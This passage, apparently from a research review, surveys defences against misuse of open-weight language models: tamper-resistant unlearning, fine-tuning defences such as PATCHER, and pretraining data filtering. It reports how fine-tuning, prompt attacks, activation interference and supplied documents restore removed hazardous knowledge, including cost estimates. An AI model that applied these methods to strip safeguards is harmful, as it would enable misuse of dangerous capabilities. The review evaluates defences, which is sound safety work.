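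Running the same attack with a different, widely used software implementation made the recovery more consistent. The format of the questions also mattered. An early TAR model scored about 25% when the experimenters compared the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters. It scored above 45%, although nobody had fine-tuned it, when they asked the same questions in its usual chat format and had people or another model read its written replies. The second version of TAR did not have this weakness, but it had become overly cautious about harmless biology questions.

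These results suggest that the knowledge was still in the model. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the TAR model only on its retain text, which should not have taught it anything TAR was meant to remove. This also restored much of the WMDP biology score. They found something similar for RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions.

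Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR withstood some attacks because it made the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, which damaged the model. If so, TAR made the safeguard harder to remove but did little to change the underlying capability.

The averages in the original paper also made TAR look stronger than it was. In the first version, 20 of the 28 attacks on the biology safeguard were variations on the same approach. A kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources did get past TAR, as its developers reported, but it accounted for only two of the 28 attacks and so barely affected the average. An attacker will use whichever attack works, so the worst result is more informative than the average. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, as the makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary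 tools for 15 minutes.

Che and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct, including versions of TAR and circuit breaking trained to remove biology knowledge. They tried five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's weights or internal activity. They also gave each method a score for how selectively it had worked before any attack:

$$S = \frac{(W_0 - W) - (U_0 - U)}{W_0 - 0.25}$$

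Here $W_0$ and $W$ are the WMDP biology scores before and after unlearning, and $U_0$ and $U$ are the corresponding weighted averages of three tests of general ability. MT-Bench gets half the weight because it tests whether the model can write fluently. The formula gives 1 for a method that reduces the model to guessing on WMDP with no loss of general ability, and 0 for an untouched model.

The next table gives some of the results. The first four columns of figures are percentages, and the WMDP scores are for biology.

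| Model | WMDP | WMDP after best prompt attack | WMDP after best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

Circuit breaking had the best score of the eight methods. It removed nearly all of the measurable knowledge, did almost no damage, and resisted every prompt attack, but tampering then restored about nine tenths of the removed knowledge. Che and colleagues report that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning can undo the leading unlearning methods.

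TAR was the only method that kept the WMDP score low after tampering, but it cut the model's MT-Bench score from 7.8 to 1.2, leaving it hardly able to write. Qi and colleagues used other fine-tuning runs to get a TAR model above 60%, so the 36% is best taken as the least that an attacker could recover.

Developers who never publish their weights can also learn from tampering tests. Nobody can try every prompt, so a model that passes jailbreak tests may still fail against a new jailbreak. Che and colleagues found that a few steps of fine-tuning usually recovered more of the removed capability than the best prompt attacks did, and that models which resisted one kind of attack tended to resist the other. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might achieve.

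### The defences of 2026

Researchers later proposed dozens more defences and tested them in different ways. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when other researchers tested them, the best resisted several hundred.

TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues released in February 2026, applies the same tests to every defence. They ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, and tried 40 versions of each attack on each model to find the most damaging. An automatic grader scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The test measures willingness to answer, so its scores are weak evidence of how much hazardous knowledge a model has.

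An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the results can be misleading. One attack on Qwen3-8B produced a very high harmfulness score but reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Such a model might comply with every request but give little practical help.

Every model failed under its worst attack, with a harmfulness score above 0.74. Unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. A smaller set of tests found models with 32 and 70 billion parameters about as easy to tamper with.

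The experiments covered ten defences. Five, including TAR and circuit breaking, were tested using protected versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct released by their developers. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, including two of those five, to three different models. TAR was the most effective of the released versions, lowering the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. But its MMLU-Pro score was about 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Failure to give answers in the requested format accounted for 8 points of that loss, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it lowered the average harmfulness score slightly on one of the three models and had no effect on the other two.

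Some defences helped against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up at most 2% of the data, and tuned the defences for that attack. A defence called Booster then cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama 3 8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. This could matter to a company whose fine-tuning data contains a few bad examples, but it offers no protection from someone who is free to use more of them.

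One possible reason for these failures is that the simulated attacks are too short. A TAR model trains against 64-step attacks and then faces attacks many times longer. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), from June, presents a method called PATCHER that makes longer simulations affordable. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in its weights, $\delta$. They then train the original for up to 1,000 steps to give safe answers both with and without that change:

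$$L(\theta) = \alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests, and $\alpha$, usually one half, sets the weight given to the attacked version. After 1,000 steps, the developer simulates a new attack and starts again. TAR needs a new simulation for every update, whereas PATCHER uses each simulation for many updates.

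The paper supports this with a bound on $\sigma$, the relative error in the direction of each training update when the simulated attack is shorter than the real one:

$$\sigma \le \eta\,\big[M_-T_{\text{test}} + M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big] + O(\eta^2)$$

$T_{\text{train}}$ and $T_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of steps in the simulated and real attacks, $\eta$ is the step size, and the other letters are constants that depend on the shape of the losses. The bound falls as the simulated attack gets closer in length to the real one. It assumes that the real attacker uses the same data as the simulated one, which a developer cannot count on. In the experiments, lengthening the simulated attack from 50 steps to 300 helped a great deal, and lengthening it further helped less.

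The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B and compared PATCHER with plain refusal training and three other defences, including TAR. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful examples and school mathematics, the plain model gave harmful answers to 56.0% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set, while the PATCHER model did so for 18.2%. On two other sets, PATCHER's rate was less than half the plain model's. PATCHER also performed better on models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, although the larger one still gave harmful answers to 56.4% of the AdvBench requests. Training with PATCHER took 1.55 to 2.25 times as long as plain refusal training.

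These headline figures depend heavily on the grader. They come from one language model, Qwen3-Max, which disagreed fairly often with a human grader in the paper's own check. When four other models graded the answers, PATCHER was still the best method, but it reduced the average rate of harmful answers by only about a quarter, compared with almost 60% under Qwen3-Max. The protection was also weaker when the harmful examples came from other sources. Some changes to how the attacker fine-tuned the model pushed the rate of harmful answers above 60%, which the paper acknowledges as a remaining vulnerability.

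PATCHER also made some legitimate fine-tuning less effective. With a common method that saves computing resources by adjusting relatively few weights, the protected model reached 17% to 20% on a mathematics test, compared with about 30% after full fine-tuning. This is a drawback for an open-weights model, since many people download one to adapt it with limited computing resources.

Attackers do not have to fine-tune a model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that simple, well-known attacks raised the success rate against protected open-weight models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

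## Filtering biology out of pretraining: the Deep Ignorance models

The defences described so far all start with a model that has already learned the subject its developer wants it to forget. O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, removed the subject from the training data instead. By 2025 several large developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none had published exactly what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

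The experiment, first reported in August 2025, compares models trained from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Only the choice of data differed, so any sizeable difference between the models should come from the filter. The computing contract for the project's pretraining runs cost $476,000, which few researchers outside companies can afford.

### The two-stage filter

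Running a careful classifier over 410 million documents would take a lot of compute, so the filter begins with a keyword search. Along with WMDP, Li and colleagues had released a collection of 24,453 papers on subjects close to its biology questions and another of 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues gave about 15,000 papers from the first collection to Llama 3.3 70B, a large open-weights model, and had it pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. They then had it check each term's relevance to biological risk, and dropped terms that were too common in the general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, which still cover a broad range of biology. A published sample includes "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells" and "memory b cells".

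A document that contains fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus without further checks. About 92% of pretraining documents passed this way. The search needs only ordinary processors and very little compute.

The remaining documents can go to a classifier, which O'Brien and colleagues made by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on about 198,000 labelled examples. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge might appear on the web in a lecture transcript or an exam. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite papers in those forms, and added web documents that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled. The classifier gives each passage a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain the unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed a whole document if any passage in it scored above 0.0105. They set the threshold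 this low because they preferred losing harmless documents to missing relevant ones, and they did lose many harmless ones, including non-technical articles about the COVID-19 pandemic.

To work out the cost, they estimated the number of arithmetic operations needed to train one model as

$$C = 8.32\,P\,D$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The usual multiplier is about 6, and theirs was higher mainly because they repeated some calculations to save memory. With 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, training takes about $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Building the two-stage filter and applying it to the whole corpus took $2.62 \times 10^{20}$, or 0.83% as many. About half of that went on generating extra examples for the classifier, a cost that a developer would not have to pay again for the next model. The share should also be smaller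 for larger models, because the work of filtering depends on the size of the corpus and not on the size of the model that will train on it.

The paper focuses on two versions of the filter, strong and weak. Both filter the pretraining data by keyword search alone, removing every document with two or more of the terms (8.42% of the documents, or about 35 million). They differ only in the annealing phase, which contains most of the scientific papers. The strong filter again removes every document the keyword search finds, which is 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter sends those documents to the classifier and removes only the ones it flags, which is 4.96% of the annealing documents. To keep the amount of training equal, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice.

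### What the filtered models still knew

The table shows scores in per cent. The first three columns of figures are for WMDP's biology questions, a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological threats, in the three formats described earlier. Random guessing would score 25% in each. The last column is the average of four general tests: MMLU, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation).

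| Model | All questions | Guessable questions removed | Options hidden | MMLU | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |

Both filtered models score about as well as guessing would when the answer options are hidden, but 9 or 10 points above chance when the options are visible, even on the harder questions. They may have kept a little of the knowledge or may be picking up on patterns in the options. The results on the guessable questions favour the second explanation. The weakly filtered model got 57% of those right, although it could hardly answer anything without the options.

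Filtering barely changed the general scores. Almost all of the weakly filtered model's apparent improvement comes from LAMBADA, where it scored 54% and the unfiltered model 47%. Much of that gain is probably noise, because the unfiltered model scored 52% on the same test in another of the paper's evaluations. Without LAMBADA, the averages are 59.0% for the unfiltered model, 59.2% with the weak filter and 58.3% with the strong one. The strong filter did lower the MMLU score by almost two points.

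O'Brien and colleagues had not expected that discarding so much text would have so little effect. In EleutherAI's summary of the project, they write that the result made them think developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. More precise filtering also made little difference. When they trained models with the classifier switched on during pretraining, which let many of the flagged documents back in, the scores with hidden options stayed between 25% and 26%.

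Deep Ignorance compares filtering with circuit breaking applied to the unfiltered model. It also tests circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out the unwanted knowledge and trains against the result. It leaves out TAR because that method is expensive and damages a model's writing. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking did about equally well. Circuit breaking gave lower scores when the models could see the answer options, and filtering gave lower scores when they could not.

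Neither filtering nor circuit breaking was clearly better against prompt attacks. Circuit breaking was more resistant to an attack that put 16 solved questions in front of the real one. Filtering did better on average against an automated search for a string of text that raised the model's score on any question. If prompt attacks were a developer's only concern, these results would give little reason to choose filtering, which has to happen before pretraining, over circuit breaking, which can be added to a finished model in a short fine-tuning run.

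### Further training on biology and on harmless text

The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further. For the adversarial test, they used the collection of papers that Li and colleagues had drawn on to write the WMDP questions, which is nearly ideal material for an attacker. Each run went through the collection twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens.

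The circuit-broken model's score returned to the level of the unfiltered model after a small part of this training. The filtered models also learned some of the missing biology and their scores rose, but they were still noticeably lower than the unfiltered model's at the end. O'Brien and colleagues call this resistance, which they define as a score that stays below that of a model that never had the safeguard.

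Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps, so O'Brien and colleagues describe their result as a more than tenfold improvement. The comparison is rough, because other researchers used different models and different amounts of text per step. One earlier study ran 3,000 steps, for instance, but used only a single example in each. O'Brien and colleagues also report the average of four runs on each model, although an attacker would keep the best run, as Qi and colleagues pointed out about TAR.

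The 10,000 steps were also small. Together they used as much text as 73 steps of pretraining, less than 0.06% of what each model had already been trained on.

The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with encyclopedia articles in place of the biology papers. The filtered models' WMDP scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though the articles were not meant to teach the model about biological threats. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the two methods do different things. Circuit breaking had only disrupted the model's use of knowledge it still had, whereas the filtered models had little knowledge to restore. Undoing the filtering therefore requires someone to find relevant biology texts and train on them deliberately, so a company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is unlikely to remove the safeguard by accident.

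Filtering had one weakness under tampering. O'Brien and colleagues interfered with the models' internal activity while they were answering, which raised the filtered models' scores surprisingly far when the answer options were visible but did not work when they were hidden. The researchers suspect that the interference made the models better at taking multiple-choice tests and did not uncover any biology knowledge. Applying circuit breaking to the filtered models reduced the problem and made them more resistant to the prompts with solved questions. It may also have slowed relearning a little.

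### Knowledge supplied in a document

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. To find out how much this weakens filtering, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 paper abstracts from the same collection. They asked for questions that would be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. They then tested the models on these questions with and without the abstracts.

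The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap may exist because the best answers draw on both the supplied text and what a model learned in training.

Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking added often failed to answer even when the abstract contained the answer. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstracts, every combination of defences failed, because the fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking and the abstracts supplied what the filter had left out. This is a serious problem for open weights, since anyone who can download a model can do both.

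It is less clear how much such a model would help someone. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search engine could read the same documents without it. Their test does not show how much the model would help, because they designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them from the abstract, and a good score shows only that the model can read an abstract. A model would be more dangerous if it could find the relevant papers, notice where they disagree and explain them to a beginner, but the test does not measure those abilities.

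Models increasingly use search tools to look up what they don't know, and they can keep searching until they find a usable answer. O'Brien and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues (2025), who found that models with search tools often fail to behave safely. As models get better at finding and combining sources, they depend less on what they memorised in pretraining, so developers get less protection from filtering the pretraining data. A very capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from the general biology it was allowed to learn.

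This leads to an argument that filtering is redundant. A developer already needs some way to stop a model from misusing documents it finds, such as an inference filter or training that makes the model unwilling to help. If those measures work, they should also stop it from misusing what it remembers. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a model that stays on the developer's own machines, although filtering would still help whenever the other measures failed. It is much weaker for open-weight models, where the model's lack of knowledge may be the only safeguard left.

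For a closed model, the ability to use supplied knowledge could even be an advantage. In the first version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues proposed that a provider could pretrain one filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use research only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. They did not test this, and their results do not show whether a model that first reads about virology in a prompt would be much use to an expert.

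### Training on false biology

If leaving out true information helps, teaching false information might help more, because an attacker would have to correct the model's mistakes as well as fill the gaps. A team at Anthropic had already reported some success in changing a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had Claude write two altered versions of the collection of papers, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one that replaced the advanced material with a jumble of school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the training data for the annealing phase of filtered models.

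The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly when the models could see the answer options. On the other tests they did not help, and they often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. O'Brien and colleagues found this surprising, since false biology should not teach a model true facts. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with the language of the subject to guess better. They also think the errors were too scattered to form a consistent set of false beliefs, because Claude had rewritten each paper separately. The experiment does not rule out using false documents, but a developer would need to plan them much more carefully and use a test on which guessing helps less.

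### What 300 million tokens of resistance is worth

O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that their filter would stop a determined attacker. They acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone equipped and skilled enough to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. According to EleutherAI's summary, the researchers do not expect filtering to withstand training on unlimited good data, but they hope it will be enough against people who have little such data.

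The computing is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study partly from the UK AI Security Institute, estimates that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100. The original four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. A single full run would need about 10 processor-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. The Effective Altruism Forum post mentioned earlier gave a figure of about $200, roughly the cost of all four runs at that price. Training one of the models originally took more than 15,000 processor-hours on slightly older hardware.

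The $50 pays for a run of the length that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Their filtered models had not fully caught up by the end of it, so a complete reversal might take longer. But the researchers warn that their results are only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and that a different approach might well work better. Neither possibility is likely to raise the cost from $100 to an amount that would deter anyone.

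The dispute is therefore about whether an attacker could get suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this would be difficult. They note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and infer that a good enough collection of texts might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable help from experts. Maiwald and colleagues accept that their estimate assumes a suitable dataset is available, which may not always be true, and that some people would not know how to fine-tune a model.

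The $200,000 figure probably overstates the difficulty. It covers the whole benchmark, including thousands of questions that experts wrote and checked, but the fine-tuning used only the papers, which came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. The argument also has a more general weakness, since everything the filter removed came from public sources and the missing knowledge is therefore public too. An attacker just lacks a convenient collection of it. O'Brien and colleagues seem to have had this in mind when they decided not to release the removed documents.

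O'Brien and colleagues reply that WMDP is harmless by design, and they think the expertise to assemble truly dangerous material may be substantially harder to find. Someone who could recognise the right papers might not need the model's help. But nobody has measured how carefully the texts have to be chosen, and they say the relationship between the effort of building such a dataset and the results of training on it is not well understood. If a large, carelessly chosen set of virology papers worked nearly as well as an expert selection, the data would not be much of an obstacle.

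The figure of 300 million tokens also depends heavily on how the researchers measured recovery. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained smaller models with medicine as a harmless forget domain, as Rathi and Radford had done. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the corpus, and then measured how much medical text a filtered model needed to be trained on before its loss on other medical papers matched that of an unfiltered model. A model with about 1 billion parameters needed 0.1 million tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The smallest model, with 113 million parameters, needed slightly more.

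That is about 3,000 times less text than O'Brien and colleagues used, but the experiments differ in almost every respect. The models were smaller, they had trained on far less text, and the other 80% of their corpus probably still contained a good deal of medicine. The measure also matters, because a model can lower its loss on medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which may take much less text than learning enough facts to pass an exam. A developer who reports that a filter withstands a certain number of tokens has to say which test the model was still failing, and the number may not hold for another subject or a larger model.

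Glarou and Jaggi mainly wanted to know whether a developer could make the ignorance last longer. After every 50 steps of pretraining on the filtered corpus, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. The largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. For the smallest model, the increase was only threefold, although the settings for the largest were slightly different. The loss on general text hardly changed, but the models lost somewhat more of their biology knowledge than with filtering alone.

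This did better than the false documents, perhaps because it acts directly on the model's predictions and doesn't require the model to treat false text as true. The gain is still small in absolute terms. Two million tokens is less than 1% of the text in the Deep Ignorance attack. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning, their model was no worse at medical questions than one made with a more precise filter.

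## What filtering costs: Anthropic's CBRN experiment and token-level filtering

O'Brien and colleagues set their filter to catch as much relevant text as possible and accepted the loss of many harmless documents. A company whose customers include chemists and biologists has more reason to worry about that loss. In August 2025, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues), an experiment that measured both that loss and the loss of dangerous knowledge. The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from a pretraining corpus and trained new models on what remained.

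### Choosing a classifier

The team compared several ways of finding harmful text, which required very different amounts of compute. The least demanding searched for names on a list. Another counted words and pairs of words. A third used two language models, one of them specialised in harmful text, and flagged any document that the specialised model predicted much better than the ordinary one did. The team also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model, judge documents against written rules. To balance compute against accuracy, they fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples.

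The team had no documents already known to be harmful or harmless for testing the classifiers, so they generated some. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests wrote the harmful documents by answering WMDP questions, and the ordinary version wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology exam questions. The team scored most of the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of harmful text a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

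Running the large model over a whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Chen and colleagues used the small one and tried adding the large one as a second step. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents in each. The two-step filter failed, as the model trained on its output did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that real web documents differ too much from the generated ones on which the large model had done well. Adding the list of names to the small classifier did not consistently help either, so they used the small classifier by itself.

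### What a 33% reduction means

Anthropic's headline result is that filtering reduced harmful capability by 33%. The underlying figures are accuracies on WMDP, the harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and they fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the team counted only the part of each score above that:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

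The model lost one third of its margin over guessing. Each accuracy has a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 25% to 41% if both accuracies were at the edges of their ranges. The team also picked the filter's threshold after seeing results at several settings, so the reduction may be slightly overstated.

By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 46% of the margin on the full set of WMDP biology questions, lowering the score from 52.8% to 39.9%. With the answer options hidden, it removed the whole margin. Some of the 5.8 points that Anthropic's filtered model kept could therefore reflect skill at guessing from the options, and the 33% loss may understate how much knowledge Anthropic's filter removed. However, Anthropic's unfiltered model scored only 33.7%, so the result is weak evidence about a model that scores 80%.

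The tests of harmless capabilities covered prose, computer code, mathematics, the general exam MMLU, and the chemistry and biology questions within MMLU. None of the scores fell significantly at the chosen threshold. When the team filtered more aggressively, chemistry and biology scores fell most, as expected for the subjects closest to the hazard. The mathematics results were noisy; some thresholds seemed to hurt and others to help. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for future work, so their experiment measures the immediate effects of filtering but not how durable they are.

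### Precision and recall

A filter can make two kinds of mistake. Precision is the share of removed documents that really belonged to the forget domain, and recall is the share of forget-domain documents that the filter removed:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant documents removed}}{\text{all documents removed}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant documents removed}}{\text{all relevant documents}}$$

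A filter with low precision removes a lot of harmless text, and one with low recall leaves in dangerous text that the model can learn from. The keyword search used by O'Brien and colleagues had a precision of 44.02% and a recall of 98.21% on their labelled test documents, and it removed 8.42% of the pretraining corpus. If those rates held for the whole corpus, the search would remove 84,200 of every million documents. About 37,100 of these would be relevant to the stand-in for biological threats, and 47,100 would be harmless. About 680 other relevant documents would remain in the corpus.

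Precision on the web is probably lower. More than a third of the test documents were relevant, a far higher share than on the web, and precision falls when relevant documents are rarer. A better guide comes from about 75,000 web documents that the keyword search flagged, of which Llama 3.3 70B judged only about 11% relevant. The table shows what each precision would imply for a million documents, with recall unchanged.

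| Documents per million | Precision of 44% | Precision of 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, removed | 37,100 | 9,600 |
| Harmless, removed | 47,100 | 74,600 |
| Relevant, left in | 680 | 175 |

The recall figure is also less certain than it looks, because the keyword search had already flagged every web document in the test set and so could not miss any of them. The 98% therefore mostly measures recall on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The test set excluded web pages that conveyed the same knowledge without using two of the listed terms, so the number of relevant documents left in the corpus could be much higher than the table suggests.

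Even 680 in a million would be about 280,000 documents across the whole corpus. The filtered models still scored no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden, so a filter evidently doesn't have to be perfect to work on a model of that size. A larger model might learn more from the documents the filter missed.

A developer can usually trade one kind of mistake for the other by moving the classifier's threshold. When O'Brien and colleagues raised theirs from 0.0105 to 0.5, the share of documents removed from the annealing data fell from 4.96% to 2.02%. Reducing both kinds of mistake at once requires a better classifier or removing text in smaller units.

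### Removing tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. A document filter has to keep or discard an entire history article even if only one paragraph is about an epidemic. They tested on a corpus of educational web pages, with medicine as a harmless subject to remove. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Many other documents had a few medical tokens each, and only about 23% of the corpus had none. A model can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from short quotations in them.

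They tested two ways of filtering tokens. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but is never trained to predict them. If $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, training lowers

$$L = -\sum_{t} m_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The model still sees medical words as context for the rest of the sentence, so it may learn something about them. The other version, removal, also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, which hides the words completely but leaves gaps in the text.

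Labelling every token is harder than labelling documents, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford began with a sparse autoencoder made for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weights model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. Claude models described the features and picked out about 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. A token next to a medical one counted too if it activated even one of these features weakly, so that the label could spread from "catheter" to "insert the catheter".

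This took too much compute to run on the full corpus, so they used the labels to train a small classifier, with 224 million parameters, that reads text in both directions. It reached an F1 of 0.894 on web documents. The larger ModernBERT-Large, which O'Brien and colleagues had used for their own classifier, reached 0.812. Training on labels for whole sentences or documents made the token classifier only slightly worse, so the method may also work for subjects that have no token-level labels.

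To compare token filtering fairly with document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on data from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When the two methods reduced medical capability by the same amount, token filtering consistently reduced biology capability less.

### Effective compute

They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to see what happens with scale. Raw losses are hard to interpret, since few people know whether a loss of 3.5 on medical papers is much worse than one of 2.5. Effective compute translates the loss into the amount of training that an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. For unfiltered models, loss falls with training compute $C$ roughly as

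$$L(C) = k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute $C_f$ reaches a medical loss $L_f$. An unfiltered model would reach the same loss with compute $C_b = (k/L_f)^{1/\alpha}$, and the slowdown is $C_f/C_b$.

For the largest models, token removal produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. These slowdowns imply that, with document filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. With token removal, it did about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million.

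The 7,000 figure is so large partly because loss falls slowly as compute rises, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to an enormous difference in compute. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, for instance, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss about 2.4 times as high, and a slowdown of 30 a loss about 1.4 times as high. The figure also seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the data. The largest model took only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so a slowdown of 7,000 implies an unfiltered model smaller than any in the series. The figure is best treated as a rough order of magnitude.

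Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, because the filtered models improved more slowly at medicine than the unfiltered ones. This trend matters more than the exact figure to developers of much larger models, who might have feared that a larger model could make up for the missing text. Rathi and Radford still think the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through or from documents it finds with a search tool.

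Exam results support the loss measurements. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. Claude Sonnet 4 also graded the models' answers to common health questions for relevance, coherence and correctness. Token filtering reduced correctness by a factor of 10 according to the paper's main text, and by a factor of up to 20 according to a caption. Many of the answers were nonsense, including one that described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

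Fine-tuning on medical papers could restore the lost ability. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, catching up with an unfiltered model took the fewest tokens after RMU, the unlearning method described earlier. It took 1.5 times as many as RMU after document filtering, 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after token removal. The RMU model started with by far the highest loss on medical text, but most of the excess disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. Under every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to their pretraining compute, and this drop with model size was steepest for RMU.

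### Errors in the labels and late filtering

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the labels from the sparse autoencoder about 11% of the time. To test how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random before training. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but further increases had progressively smaller effects. Gradient routing, which sorts knowledge into different parts of the network during training, should in principle tolerate labeling errors better.

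A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold until it catches nearly all the forget domain. This also removes a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In the experiments, aggressively filtered models moved towards the desired combination of poor medical and good general performance as they grew. Aggressive filtering also made models of a given size worse at everything, so the developer needs more training compute to make up for the classifier's mistakes.

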